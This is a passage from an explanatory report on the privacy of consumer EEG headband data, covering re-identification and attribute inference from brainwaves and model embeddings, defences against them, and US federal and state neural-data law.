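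Recordings from several nights should help an attacker more. If the attacker required a match on three separate nights at the 6.39% error rate, and errors on different nights were independent, false matches would fall to about 26 (100,000 × 0.0639³), and the right person would still be among the matches 82% of the time. This overstates the attacker's success, because two people whose brainwaves look alike one night probably look alike the next. The study only used probes from a single session, so the real gain is unknown. Still, a lasting code that ties hundreds of nameless recordings together is a problem because it lets an attacker combine them.

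An attacker can also choose a stricter threshold and accept missing some people. With 93 electrodes and a four-second probe, the system still matches the right person about 35% of the time at a threshold that allows one false match in 10,000. Among 100,000 users, that threshold would produce about ten false matches. With two reference sessions and a 16-second probe from the next session, the system matches the right person 80% of the time at the same false-match rate. No such results exist for the Muse layout, which would do worse.

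Even a weak matcher is more useful when combined with other information about the person. If the user's age, sex and location leave only 50 other candidates, the one-second Muse probe would falsely match about nine of them. Somebody who already suspected one person might consider that accurate enough, and could accuse the wrong person.

People differ widely in how easily their recordings can be traced. In the four-second test with 93 electrodes, the share of missed matches at the strict threshold averaged 65%, with a standard deviation of 30 points. Some people are therefore much easier to trace than average, and they cannot learn this from a privacy policy.

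### Why small studies report higher accuracy

Identifying the person behind an EEG recording gets harder as the number of candidates grows. Kumar, Narayanan and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Evidence of Task-Independent Person-Specific Signatures in EEG using Subspace Techniques*, with nine electrodes and only on sessions left out of training. Their best system picked the right person 86.4% of the time from 30 people and 35.9% of the time from 920, which is about 330 times better than guessing. The larger dataset came from a hospital and the smaller one from a laboratory experiment, so size isn't the only difference between them.

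The 30 volunteers performed 12 different tasks, and the system could recognize people across tasks, so an attacker may not need two recordings of the same activity.

Press coverage of the *Science* investigation relied on a much smaller study from Korea University. That 2018 study identified 17 people with 88.4% accuracy, compared with 5.9% for guessing. But most studies of EEG identification have recorded each person in a single session, according to Kumar and colleagues. If the 2018 study did so too, its result is weak evidence that anyone could trace a recording made on another day.

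Error rates can be much higher across recording sessions than within one. Kumar and colleagues cite a system for 60 people whose equal error rate was 5.34% within a session and 22.0% across sessions. Nakamura and colleagues call success rates "unrealistically high" when the training and test data come from the same day, because the system can learn the exact position of the electrodes or the electrical hum in the room, which researchers may mistake for a brainwave signature.

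A match can compromise privacy whether it comes from a person's brain signals or from interference in their surroundings. A sleep headband records in the same room every night, often near the same phone charger. Any interference that stays the same could help an attacker link those nights, even if it would be useless for a login system that had to work in other places.

### Identity in a model's embeddings

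Recent audits have found that people can be identified from embeddings, the few hundred numbers that a company might share instead of a recording in the belief that they are anonymous. In the "Identity Trap" study, Lin and colleagues gave recordings from four small datasets to the brain foundation models LaBraM, CBraMod and REVE, then trained a simple classifier to identify the person from an embedding of five seconds of EEG.

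The classifier identified the right person 59% to 93% of the time with LaBraM and CBraMod, and 97% to 99.5% of the time with REVE. Guessing would have been right 1.5% to 6% of the time. Nobody had trained these models to recognize people, but patterns specific to each person help a model fill in missing brainwaves, much as a typist's habits help a phone predict the next word.

These figures come from groups of only 17 to 65 people and from caps with at least 19 electrodes. One of the four datasets also has a single recording per person, so the classifier could have identified people by quirks of the session. The results don't show that anyone could pick a Muse user out of half a million. They also concern what a model reveals about a recording fed into it, not whether it has memorized its training recordings.

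*When Certificates Fail* (Bindra, 2026) used a stricter test with separate sessions. The study trained a network to recognize emotions from 62-electrode recordings of 15 people, then tested whether the network's embeddings could also be used to identify each person. In a session held back from training, a classifier identified the right person 48.1% of the time, compared with 6.7% for guessing.

Part of the signature is how steeply brainwaves weaken as their frequency rises, which varies from person to person. When Lin and colleagues removed this slope from the recordings, the classifier's accuracy fell by 9 to 19 points for LaBraM and CBraMod. Removing the peaks at particular frequencies, such as the alpha rhythm, made almost no difference. The classifier identified people from REVE's embeddings almost as well without the slope, so REVE must also capture something else that identifies them.

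The audit also tested a way to remove identity from the embeddings. Each embedding can be treated as a point in space, and one person's points cluster around their own average. The method finds the directions in which these averages differ and removes the variation along them. Afterwards, the simple classifier did no better than guessing. A more flexible classifier still matched up to 56% of samples from REVE to the right person, but at most 7% from LaBraM and CBraMod.

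Erasing identity from the embeddings can even make them more useful. Accuracy at detecting whether someone was doing mental arithmetic rose by 6 to 12 points, because differences between people had been interfering with detection. Bindra similarly found, on a smaller scale, that removing 12 identity directions lowered the identification rate by 18 points and left emotion recognition about as accurate as before.

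This defence works for states that come and go, but it fails for a diagnosis such as dementia, which stays the same in all of a person's recordings. The features that separate patients from healthy people then also help tell one person from another, so erasing identity erases the diagnosis too. Interaxon has advertised its model as a way to find signs of early cognitive decline, so this defence would remove some of the information the company most wants to keep.

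### What it costs to hide identity in the data

Other researchers have tried to change recordings, or measures computed from them, before anyone else receives them. Fuhrmeister, Pelzer and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Privacy and Utility*, generated artificial sleep EEG from real recordings. Sadiq and Toorani added random noise to summary measures, and Muhaimin and Nagarajan altered the relationships between electrodes. The attacker in the table has trained on the protected data.

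| Defence | People | Correct identification, before and after | Guessing | Cost to usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial sleep EEG (Fuhrmeister and colleagues) | 35 | 86% → 65% or 62% | 2.9% | Sleep staging loses 1 to 3 points |
| Noise on summary measures (Sadiq and Toorani) | 17 | Not tested | – | Epilepsy detection falls from 67.5% to 50%, the same as guessing |
| Altered electrode relationships (Muhaimin and Nagarajan) | 9 | 90.8% → 15.6% | 11.1% | Decoding of imagined movements loses 7.0 points |
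| The same, on a larger dataset | 54 | 90.8% → 9.9% | 1.9% | Decoding loses 2.1 points |

**Artificial sleep EEG.** Fuhrmeister and colleagues trained a network to rewrite two-channel sleep recordings while two other models judged the results. One judge assigned sleep stages and the other tried to identify the sleeper. In training, the network minimized this loss:

L = w₁ × L_stage − w₂ × L_identity + w₃ × L_distance

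- L_stage is the error of the sleep-staging model.
- L_identity is the error of the identification model. The minus sign means that the network gains when this model fails.
- L_distance is the difference between the new signal and the original, which keeps the output looking like EEG.
- w₁, w₂ and w₃ set how much each part counts.

The network mostly learned to fool one particular identification model. That model's accuracy fell from 86% to 3%, almost exactly what guessing would give. But a new identification model trained on the artificial recordings was right 65% of the time. The figure was 62% for a version of the network built around a different sleep-staging model.

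The paper gives these reductions as 21% and 24%, but they are percentage points. Relative to the original 86%, the attacker's accuracy fell by about 24% and 28%. The data lose little of their usefulness overall, but the loss is uneven. In the first version, the score for detecting REM sleep fell from 0.75 to 0.67, which would matter to someone studying dreams. A few sleepers also remained far easier to identify than the rest, and the researchers suggest leaving such people out of data releases.

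The 86% starting point is informative because it came from only two channels recorded at home. But the training and test data may have included parts of the same nights, which would make identification easier.

**Differential privacy.** This is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change a result, and it holds whatever method the attacker uses. A randomized procedure M meets the limit if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's data, and any set of outcomes S:

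Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Pr means probability. The smaller ε (epsilon) is, the less an outcome can reveal about any one person. δ (delta) is a small allowance for failure. Engineers usually meet the limit by adding noise, and a smaller ε requires more of it.

Sadiq and Toorani reduced each patient's EEG to 363 summary measures and added noise with ε = 10. This is a weak privacy guarantee because it allows an outcome to be up to about 22,000 (e¹⁰) times as likely with one person's data as with another's. The noise was still about 19 times as strong as the signal, and a model trained on the result labelled all 17 patients as epileptic, though only five were. Without the noise, the model detected only three of those five.

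The method did so badly partly because each patient had a separate row in the table. Differential privacy works best when a result pools many people, since each person then makes little difference to it. Hiding a person who has their own row takes enough noise to obscure the whole row. Muhaimin and Nagarajan got a similar result when they applied differential privacy to each stretch of recording. Identification accuracy fell to between 22% and 34%, but accuracy in decoding four imagined movements fell to between 29% and 36%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

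Engineers can instead add noise while they train a model. With hundreds of thousands of users, this might reduce accuracy much less, but it would protect people only from what the finished model reveals. The recordings on the company's servers would be as traceable as before.

Bradbury cited a Norwegian study, probably the paper by Sadiq and Toorani, as evidence that recordings can identify people even after names are removed. But Sadiq and Toorani did not test any re-identification attack. The work by Fallahi and colleagues would have supported the claim better.

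Muhaimin and Nagarajan's method alters covariance, a measure of how strongly the signals at each pair of electrodes rise and fall together. Each person's covariance has a characteristic average and spread. The method shifts each person's average to the group's average, then reshapes their spread to match the group's. It calculates these adjustments from one session and applies them unchanged to the next.

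This defence is the most successful of the three against attackers that use covariance. It reduced decoding's margin over guessing moderately, by about 15% on the smaller dataset and 14% on the larger, although some other decoders lost more.

Attackers that use something other than covariance did far better. A neural network that works directly on the waveform still identified 83.3% of samples from the nine people, down from 94.4%, and 38.1% from the 54, down from 79.1%. In the same tests, an earlier defence that adds specially designed noise to the waveform cut the neural network's success from 68.7% to 8.5% but left the best covariance attacker at 90.8%. Muhaimin and Nagarajan consider it an open question whether one dataset can resist both kinds of attacker at once.

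## What private traits can brainwaves reveal?

Consumer EEG can show fairly reliably whether someone is asleep and give a rough idea of their age. The evidence that it reveals illnesses is weaker, the evidence that it reveals personality is weaker still, and it does not read thoughts.

Attribute inference means working out a trait, such as age or a health condition, from data that does not explicitly include it. This is a separate risk from identifying the person behind an anonymous recording. A headband maker that analyses recordings in its customers' accounts already knows whose they are, so it can link any trait it infers to a customer's name.

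### From sleep stages to personality

Several of the best recent figures come from *BrainCodes* (Avramidis, Tashev and Emmanouilidou, 2026), which introduced a small brain foundation model and compared it with larger ones. All the results in this table come from tests on new people, and the percentages are balanced accuracy.

| State or trait | Source | People | Channels | Result | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
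| Asleep or awake | Tai | 13 | 2 | 90.7% | 50% |
| Sleep stage | Avramidis and colleagues | 100 | 6 | 79.6% | 20% |
| Mental arithmetic or rest | Avramidis and colleagues | 36 | 20 | 77.2% | 50% |
| Age | Banville and colleagues | 1,020 | 4 | 7.6 years off | 11.4 years off |
| Seizure under way | Avramidis and colleagues | 14 | 29 | 82.7% | 50% |
| Abnormal hospital EEG | Avramidis and colleagues | 2,329 | 21 | 81.1% | 50% |

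**Sleep and drowsiness.** Sleep is the easiest state to detect because it changes the whole signal, and even two electrodes pick up the large, slow waves of deep sleep. Light sleep is harder to detect: in the home recordings that Fuhrmeister and colleagues used, a staging model scored 0.90 out of 1 for wakefulness but only 0.36 for N1, the lightest stage. Headbands can also detect drowsiness. *A Systemic Review of Available Low-Cost EEG Headsets Used for Drowsiness Detection* describes a study of 23 people wearing a Muse, in which the strength of the frequency bands indicated drowsiness better than blinking did.

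**Age and sex.** Age is the lasting trait with the strongest evidence, which comes from recordings made with Muse headbands. The 7.6-year error in the table comes from recordings of a full night's sleep. Estimates from four to eight minutes of meditation were off by an average of 9.3 years, compared with 12.1 years for always guessing the median age. That is usually accurate enough to tell a 25-year-old from a 70-year-old, but not a 40-year-old from a 45-year-old.

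A company may also be interested in the gap between a user's estimated and actual age. If the model estimates that a 50-year-old is 60, the gap could reflect premature ageing or illness. But the model's average error is 7.6 years, so a ten-year gap is not unusual, and Banville and colleagues had no medical information to check such gaps against.

Hashemi and colleagues found "subtle but robust" differences between the brainwaves of men and women among more than 6,000 Muse users. A robust difference between two averages can still be too small to show whether a particular recording came from a man or a woman.

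**Epilepsy and sleep disorders.** The model detected seizures while they were happening. It did not identify who has epilepsy from an ordinary night's recording, which is what an insurer would want to know. The "abnormal EEG" result is broad, because a recording can be abnormal for many reasons. A headband that can identify sleep stages can show that someone wakes often, but not why.

**Depression, cognitive decline and substance use.** Studies of these traits are often small. For the *NeuralBench* comparison, Banville and colleagues used 19-electrode recordings from 64 people for depression and 60-electrode recordings from 129 people for Parkinson's disease. They concluded that clinical predictions remain "highly challenging" even for the best models. *OmniEEG-Bench* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on new people and listed Parkinson's, but not depression, among the especially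 difficult tasks. Most models did better than guessing across the benchmark, but a diagnosis needs to be much more accurate than that.

Small studies also make the scores unstable. If researchers hold back a tenth of 64 people for testing, the score depends on about six people, and one mistake changes it by about 17 percentage points. *LEAD* (2025), which presents an EEG model for detecting Alzheimer's disease, warns that accuracy can depend heavily on who is in the test group, so the researchers trained a new model for each of several random splits and combined the results.

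Magee, Ienca and Farahany (2024) write in *Beyond neural data* that researchers have predicted drug use, mental health conditions, personality and sexual orientation with "remarkable accuracy". But that claim covers eye-tracking and heart-rate data as well as EEG, so it doesn't show that brainwaves alone are enough to predict these traits.

**Personality.** Predictions of personality are hard to test because they are usually checked against questionnaires that people fill in about themselves. Neither the personality task in Lu and colleagues' benchmark nor the Ben-Gurion University work that Tech Times UK cited establishes that a four-electrode headband could reveal personality.

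### Pictures, words and the 2012 side-channel study

Detecting what someone is seeing or hearing is harder than detecting sleep. In tests by Lu and colleagues, models did poorly at identifying whether a person was seeing a picture of something living or non-living, and whether they were hearing speech played forwards or backwards. Both tasks have only two possible answers, so they are far simpler than reading a sentence in someone's mind.

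An attacker who chooses the pictures has an easier job. In 2012, Martinovic and colleagues showed chosen stimuli to people wearing consumer headsets, and the brain responses hinted at private facts. They called this a side-channel attack, because the information leaks through a route that nobody designed for it. An attack of this kind can work as follows:

1. Show the person a series of items, such as the names of several banks, including the one they use.
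2. Record the EEG after each item. Something familiar or important tends to produce a larger wave about 300 milliseconds later, called the P300.
3. Repeat the items and average the responses to each one. Noise hides a single response, but averaging 25 responses cuts random noise to a fifth.
4. Guess that the item with the largest average response is the one that means something to the person.

The attacker gets a better guess, not a readout of somebody's memory. According to Magee and colleagues, researchers have used techniques of this kind to uncover "proxies" for PINs and bank account details. A headband's few electrodes don't rule out such an attack. In a 60-person experiment described in the review of low-cost headsets, a Muse picked up the P300.

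Passive sleep recording is different because nobody shows the sleeper bank names. An attacker who doesn't know what the person saw or heard, and when, has nothing to match the brainwaves against.

That protection depends on the recording staying passive, but some products already combine EEG with sound. Muse users can play audio from the app as they fall asleep, so the app could log when each sound played. A maker of EEG headphones could combine all-day recordings with a phone's record of songs, adverts and web pages. In the feature that Scientific American republished, the neuroethicist Marcello Ienca argues that brain responses to such stimuli could reveal how a person's attention and decisions relate to a particular stimulus. The coverage of the *Science* investigation doesn't describe any company doing this.

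### What carries over to four electrodes?

Age prediction clearly carries over, since the Muse study used only four electrodes. For other traits the evidence is mixed. Avramidis and colleagues simulated a four-electrode device by discarding the other channels, and their model kept 91% of its performance on average. They also tested it on recordings from real wearable devices:

- With a Muse and 19 people, the model distinguished three categories of imagined movement with 58.9% accuracy, compared with 33.3% for guessing. The best of the older models reached 50.8%.
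- With a Muse and only four people, it distinguished three mental states with 81.6% accuracy. The scores varied so much between rounds that this test can't show which model is best.
- With electrodes in the ears of ten people, it sorted sleep recordings into six categories with 52.5% accuracy, compared with 16.7% for guessing.

The first result is surprising because a Muse has no electrodes over the top of the head. The model may have relied partly on signals from the eyes or muscles, which can reveal a trait as well as brainwaves can.

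Lu and colleagues got worse results. When they blanked out 60% or 80% of the electrodes, most models did little better than guessing. But they blanked out a random set for each sample and did not retrain the underlying models. A headband always has the same four electrodes, so its maker can adapt a model to them. The simulation by Avramidis and colleagues is probably closer to what a company could achieve, though laboratory recordings are cleaner than those from a headband worn at home.

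### How familiar people inflate accuracy

Some high accuracy figures, including the 90% result for stress detection, come from studies that used the same people for training and testing. *Best Practices in EEG Analysis* (2026) explains that stretches of EEG recorded close together share slow signal drifts, electrode contact quality and the person's general state. If one stretch is in the training data and its neighbour is in the test data, the model can match them without learning anything useful.

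The problem is worse for a lasting trait such as a diagnosis, because the right answer is the same in all of a person's recordings. Suppose researchers train and test a Parkinson's detector on the same 40 people. A model that had only learned to recognize those people could score 100%, but it would be guessing on a 41st.

*The role of data partitioning on the performance of EEG-based deep learning* (2025) compared five ways of dividing data into training and test sets, using more than 100,000 trained models and tasks that included detecting Parkinson's and Alzheimer's disease. It concluded that researchers should normally divide the data by person, so that no one's recordings appear in both sets. Such overlap is less of a problem in sleep staging, because nearly everyone passes through all the stages, so recognizing the sleeper doesn't reveal the stage.

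One Muse study in the review of low-cost headsets reported up to 95.3% accuracy in estimating a driver's mental workload, but it had only one participant.

Testing on familiar people is sometimes reasonable, though. A company that already has labelled recordings from a customer has an advantage in analysing that customer's next one, so the high figure is a fair estimate for those customers, but not for strangers.

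### What an embedding gives away

Tai tested how much the embeddings from three brain foundation models, BIOT, LaBraM and EEGPT, reveal about the EEG when the recordings themselves stay private. The attacker in this audit works as follows:

1. Collect EEG recordings from other people and run them through the model, to get pairs of recordings and embeddings.
2. Train a decoder, a second and much smaller model, to predict each recording's spectrum from its embedding. The spectrum describes how strong the signal is at each frequency.
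3. Apply the decoder to embeddings from new people, without access to their recordings.

The main tests used 20 people and 16 electrodes. In each of five rounds, 13 people provided the training data and the other seven provided the test data.

A decoder could appear to succeed by predicting a typical spectrum for everyone. Tai therefore repeated the attack with fake embeddings made of random numbers, and with real embeddings shuffled so that they belonged to the wrong recordings. The score is the decoder's advantage over the better of these two controls:

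gain = corr(A, g(E)) − max corr(A, g(C))

- A is the true spectrum.
- E is the real embedding, and g(E) is the decoder's prediction from it.
- C is a control embedding, and "max" picks the control that did best.
- corr is the correlation, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for no relationship.

On new people, the strongest decoder's average gains were 0.40 for BIOT, 0.39 for EEGPT and 0.28 for LaBraM. The controls were near zero, so a gain of 0.40 means a correlation of about 0.4, which accounts for about 16% of the variation. At that level, the attacker recovers only the rough shape of the spectrum. When the same people were in the training data, the gains rose to between 0.49 and 0.75.

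Tai also tried to recover sleep stages from LaBraM embeddings of two-channel sleep recordings. An attacker identified the stages of new people with 50.9% balanced accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing.

**Moving a decoder between models.** Each model produces its own kind of embedding, so a decoder trained on BIOT's embeddings can't use LaBraM's directly. Tai used a simple formula, called a "bridge", to convert one model's embeddings into the other's. To fit the bridge, an attacker needs some recordings that have gone through both models. The method worked in all six directions between the three models, with average gains of 0.24 to 0.44 on new people. Keeping a model's design secret may offer little protection if an attacker can send recordings through it.

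Tai added random noise to the embeddings, which hid people's identities better than it hid their spectra. At the highest noise level, identity matching among known people fell to 26% for BIOT and 17% for the other two models, but the spectral gains for the same people were still between 0.22 and 0.35. This is probably because an embedding spreads spectral information across many of its numbers, so much of the random noise cancels out when a decoder combines them.

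An attacker who knows how much noise the company added can improve their accuracy slightly by giving more weight to the numbers that usually vary more. The weight for each number is s² / (s² + σ²), where s² is its usual variance and σ² is the noise variance. If the noise variance is 4, a number whose usual variance is 4 gets a weight of 0.5, and one whose usual variance is 1 gets 0.2. At the highest noise level, this weighting raised the accuracy of telling sleep from wakefulness from 79.9% to 81.7%, compared with 90.7% without noise.

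The audit also trained the small sleep-detection classifier with differential privacy. The leak shrank only when the classifier stopped being useful. This is weaker evidence against differential privacy than it may seem, because sleep was both the private attribute and what the classifier was meant to detect, and no defence could hide whether someone is asleep while still letting the classifier detect it.

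The audit recovered spectral features and sleep stages, but not diagnoses, raw signals or the identity of unseen people, and each of its datasets was small. A spectrum is not very private in itself, but models that estimate age or sleep stage rely heavily on the same information.

The benchmark by Lu and colleagues comes closer to testing for private traits. In its main test, they left each foundation model unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on its embeddings, much as an attacker would, for tasks that included predicting age, sex and depression. Developers treat a high score on such a task as a sign of a good model, but it also means that anyone who receives the embeddings can infer more about the people they came from. Avramidis and colleagues advise treating what a model extracts from EEG as identifiable data.

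### One rare condition, 100,000 users

Muse has advertised a model that could detect anomalies that point to emerging neurological problems. Even an accurate detector would produce mostly false alarms if a company used it to screen all its customers for a rare condition.

Suppose a company screens 100,000 users for a condition that affects one person in 200. Its detector catches 90% of the people who have the condition and wrongly flags 10% of those who don't. These assumed rates are better than any of the health results in the table above.

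- People with the condition: 100,000 ÷ 200 = 500, of whom the detector flags 450.
- People without it: 99,500, of whom the detector flags 9,950.
- Share of flagged people who have the condition: 450 ÷ 10,400 = 4.3%.

About 96% of the flags are wrong. To make at least half of them right, the company would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 10% to about 0.45%. Retesting people on another night would help only partly, because a healthy person with unusual brainwaves would probably be flagged again.

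A doctor could not treat such a flag as a diagnosis, but an insurer might still profit from using it. Flagged users are nearly nine times as likely as the average user to have the condition, so an insurer could decide to charge all 10,400 of them more, including the 9,950 who don't have it.

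## What does United States law require of these companies?

No federal law specifically covers brainwave recordings from consumer devices. The health privacy law HIPAA rarely applies, so the main federal check on headband makers is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against companies that deceive customers or treat them unfairly. Six states have passed privacy laws that name neural data, and most require consent before a company uses it. But these laws generally exempt properly de-identified data, and several apply only to companies with more customers in the state than a headband maker is likely to have.

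### Why HIPAA rarely applies

HIPAA, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996, protects medical information according to who holds it. Its privacy rules bind health insurers, most hospitals and doctors, and the contractors that handle patients' records for them. They do not bind a company that sells headbands directly to the public. According to *Neural Data Added to Consumer Privacy Laws* (2026), a guide by the law firm Revision Legal, HIPAA does not protect the vast majority of consumer neurotechnology data because that data comes from outside healthcare.

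HIPAA covers a headband recording that a sleep clinic makes and stores in a patient's file. If the patient buys the same headband and wears it at home, HIPAA doesn't cover the recording on the maker's servers. If the patient shows the sleep report to a doctor, HIPAA would cover only the doctor's copy.

Whether HIPAA applies depends on who holds the data, not on the kind of device that recorded it. ZME Science contrasts wellness gadgets with medical devices such as Neuralink's brain implant, which it describes as subject to HIPAA. That is roughly right in practice, since hospitals implant such devices.

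Extending HIPAA to headbands wouldn't necessarily stop companies from training AI on the recordings. A hospital that de-identifies its records to HIPAA's standard can use them without asking the patients, and a headband maker under the same rules could do the same.

### What the Federal Trade Commission can do

Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits unfair or deceptive practices in most consumer businesses. These can include the collection, use and sharing of neural data, according to Antonopoulos's *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy*, an analysis for a professional association of privacy specialists. Colorado legislators therefore went too far when they declared in *House Bill 24-1058* (2024), the first state law on neural data, that noninvasive devices outside medical settings "operate without regulation or data protection standards."

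The two words have separate legal tests:

- A practice is deceptive if a statement or omission is likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something that would affect their choices.
- A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, customers can't reasonably avoid it, and benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it.

A policy that doesn't mention AI training could be deceptive if what it does say gives customers a false impression. For example, a policy that mentions only scientific research might lead them to believe that the company won't build a commercial model from their recordings. EMOTIV's 2025 statement that EEG data "cannot identify you" may be easier to challenge as deceptive, because it is a definite factual claim that published research contradicts.

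Unfairness is harder to prove. Customers couldn't avoid a use they had never heard of, but the FTC would also have to show substantial injury, and nobody has documented a case in which AI training harmed a headband user.

The FTC has objected to retroactive changes to privacy policies for more than 20 years. In 2004 it brought a case against Gateway Learning, which sold the *Hooked on Phonics* reading program. The company had promised not to share customers' personal information, then rented it to marketers and later rewrote its policy to allow this. The FTC alleged that applying the new policy to information collected under the old one was unfair. In 2023 it made a similar allegation against the genetic-testing company 1Health.io, which had broadened its data-sharing policy without notifying existing customers or getting their consent.

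The Federal Trade Commission's general position is that a company needs customers' express consent before it uses data it has already collected in a way materially different from what it originally told them. In February 2024, the agency's staff applied this principle to AI, warning that a company may be acting unfairly or deceptively if it starts using customers' data for AI training and tells them only through a quiet, retroactive change to its terms.

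This comes close to describing what Interaxon reportedly did. But Gateway Learning had broken a specific promise, whereas a company that reserved the right to "improve the Services" can argue that AI training was not a change. The 2004 and 2023 cases ended in settlements, so no court ruled on the FTC's theory in either. Staff guidance isn't binding law.

Antonopoulos expects another FTC regulation, the Health Breach Notification Rule, to apply to neural data. It requires certain companies that hold personal health records to notify people when someone obtains their identifiable information without authorization. The rule would be more useful against a company that gave recordings to an advertiser than against one that trained a model on them in-house.

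The FTC has to apply the tests for unfairness and deception case by case, and it generally can't fine a company for a first violation of Section 5 of the FTC Act. But it can impose an order and seek penalties if the company later violates that order. In some cases it has also made companies delete models built from improperly obtained data.

### The state laws on neural data

Colorado and California passed neural-data laws in 2024, Montana and Connecticut in 2025, and Vermont in June 2026, according to Pluribus News' *States race to protect your brain waves as neurotech goes mainstream* (2026). Delaware became the sixth state on September 2. All six either added neural data to a broader privacy law or included it in a new one.

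The table uses the texts of the Connecticut and Montana laws and several legal summaries. One of them, *The "Neural Data" Goldilocks Problem* (Victory, 2025), compares the first four laws for the Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington think tank. The thresholds count each state's own residents.

| State | In force | Companies covered | Rule for neural data | De-identified data | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
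| Colorado | August 7, 2024 | Those with data on 100,000 residents, or 25,000 if they also profit from selling data | Opt-in consent | Outside the law | Attorney general and district attorneys |
| California | January 1, 2025 | Those with revenue above about $26.6 million, or that trade heavily in personal data | Limited right to opt out | Outside the law | State privacy agency and attorney general |
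| Montana | October 1, 2025 | Those that sell genetic tests or handle genetic data | Express consent, and separate consent for secondary uses | Exemption mentions only genetic data | Attorney general |
| Connecticut | July 1, 2026 | Any that handle sensitive data, with some exempt sectors | Opt-in consent, and the use must be reasonably necessary | Outside the law | Attorney general |
| Delaware | January 1, 2027 | Those with data on 10,000 residents, or 5,000 if over 20% of revenue comes from selling data | Opt-in consent, and the use must be necessary and proportionate | Outside the law | State Department of Justice |
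| Vermont | January 1, 2028 | Those with data on 35,000 residents, or sensitive data on 3,000, or that offer data on 3,000 for sale | Opt-in consent, and the use must be reasonably necessary | Outside the law | Attorney general |

Other privacy laws may cover brainwaves without naming them. Washington State's My Health My Data Act, in force for most companies since March 2024, covers measurements of bodily functions that relate to a person's health. It applies to companies of any size and lets residents sue, but it excludes de-identified data.

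**What counts as neural data.** California defines neural data as information generated by measuring activity in the "central or peripheral nervous system", as quoted in the California Assembly committee analysis. The central nervous system is the brain and spinal cord, and the peripheral nervous system is all the other nerves. California excludes anything "inferred from nonneural information". Colorado also covers both systems, but only information that a device can process or help process. The Montana Legislature's *SB 163* (2025) excludes downstream effects of nerve activity, such as pupil dilation and breathing rate. Connecticut covers only the central nervous system.

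Raw EEG fits all four definitions, and a focus score computed from it probably does too. Data from a sleep ring that measures pulse and movement probably falls outside at least some of them. A report such as "You had 90 minutes of deep sleep" could therefore be neural data when it comes from a headband but not from a ring.

Solove (2026), in *Rethinking Privacy of the Mind*, criticizes many state definitions for leaving out the peripheral nervous system. Of the first four laws, only Connecticut's leaves it out, and this makes little difference to headband users because EEG measures the brain. Solove's broader and more serious objection is that protecting neural data alone won't protect the privacy of the mind, because companies can learn a lot about people's mental activity from non-neural data.

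Colorado added "biological data", which under the law includes neural data, to its list of sensitive data. But it defined biological data as data that a company uses, or intends to use, "for identification purposes". Victory concludes that the law may cover few if any consumer uses of neural data, because companies don't normally use brainwaves to identify people. The law firm Hunton points out that the separate definition of neural data has no such condition.

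The bill's declaration of purpose supports Hunton's view because it lists biological data and neural data as separate additions, but the binding part of the law adds only biological data. If Victory is right, a company could train a sleep model on Coloradans' brainwaves without the consent the law requires for sensitive data, as long as it didn't use the recordings to identify anyone.

**California's narrow opt-out.** California lets companies use a person's neural data until that person objects, whereas Colorado requires companies to ask first. Californians can't object to uses needed to provide what they requested (Arnold & Porter, 2025). According to Victory, the state's stricter rules for sensitive data apply only when a company uses the data to infer characteristics about a consumer.

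Whether a company is inferring something about the customer could matter for AI training. Estimating a customer's "brain age" clearly infers a characteristic, but a company could argue that pretraining only predicts waveforms and infers nothing about the person. In that case, California's general privacy regulations may protect customers better than its neural-data law, because they require consent for uses that customers wouldn't reasonably expect. Even so, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology industry groups opposed the neural-data bill.

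**Montana's apparent mistake.** Montana's rules would be among the strictest if they applied to headband makers. They require separate express consent for uses beyond a product's primary purpose, and express consent before a company discloses neural data to an employer or health insurer. They also require consent to store the data outside the United States, which could affect a Canadian firm such as Interaxon.

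Montana legislators added neural data to a genetic privacy law, but the law still applies only to companies that sell genetic tests or handle genetic data (Morrison Foerster, 2025). Victory suggests that the narrow coverage may have been an oversight. Until legislators correct it, a company that sells only headbands appears to have no duties under the law.

**Connecticut's stricter consent rules.** The Connecticut General Assembly's *Substitute Senate Bill No. 1295* (2025) defines consent as a clear, specific and informed act. Accepting broad terms of use that mix data processing with unrelated matters doesn't count, so EMOTIV's 2025 practice of treating acceptance of its license as agreement would probably not meet this standard. Withdrawing consent must be at least as easy as giving it, and the company has 15 days after a withdrawal to stop using the data.

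Connecticut also requires companies to disclose whether they use personal data to train AI, but only if the AI is a large language model. A brain foundation model isn't one, so a headband maker could truthfully answer "no" while training on every customer's recordings. Vermont's new law also requires disclosure about AI training, according to Koley Jessen's *Vermont Becomes 24th State to Enact Comprehensive Consumer Privacy Law* (2026). Vermont modelled much of its law on Connecticut's, so its requirement may also be limited to large language models.

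A 2026 Delaware law will restrict sales of neural data more tightly than most states restrict any personal data. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Updating the Delaware Personal Data Privacy Act*, a company may sell sensitive data only if the sale is strictly necessary for something the customer requested. The company must also get the customer's consent and keep a record of that consent for five years. Training a model in-house isn't a sale, so these limits wouldn't apply to it.

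Vermont passed two relevant laws. One recognizes a right to "mental and neural data privacy", but it imposes no duties on businesses and doesn't define neurotechnology, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Perseverance Pays Off for Vermont Privacy Efforts* (2026). The practical protection comes from the other, a general privacy law. Until mid-2029, the attorney general may give companies 60 days to fix a violation, though it is unclear how a company would fix a model it had already trained.

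### Is a headband company big enough?

Interaxon claims more than 500,000 members. If all of them lived in the United States and were spread evenly across the population, about 8,800 would live in Colorado, 1,600 in Delaware and 1,000 in Vermont. Each number is below the state's threshold, which is 100,000 in Colorado, 10,000 in Delaware and, for sensitive data, 3,000 in Vermont. The real numbers are probably lower, because Muse also has customers in other countries.

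Personal data can include information about website visitors, so a busy online shop might still take a company past the threshold of 10,000 people in Delaware. In California, about 58,000 members would not be enough by themselves, but the law would apply if Interaxon's annual revenue were above $26.6 million or if it shared enough website visitors' data with advertisers.

Connecticut's neural-data law applies to companies of any size that handle sensitive data. It is the only one of the six state laws that clearly applies to a company as small as Interaxon, and it would cover at most about 5,400 of Interaxon's members. Colorado's neural-data law was the first in the country, but it may not apply to many of the companies that prompted it.

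### When does a recording stop being personal data?

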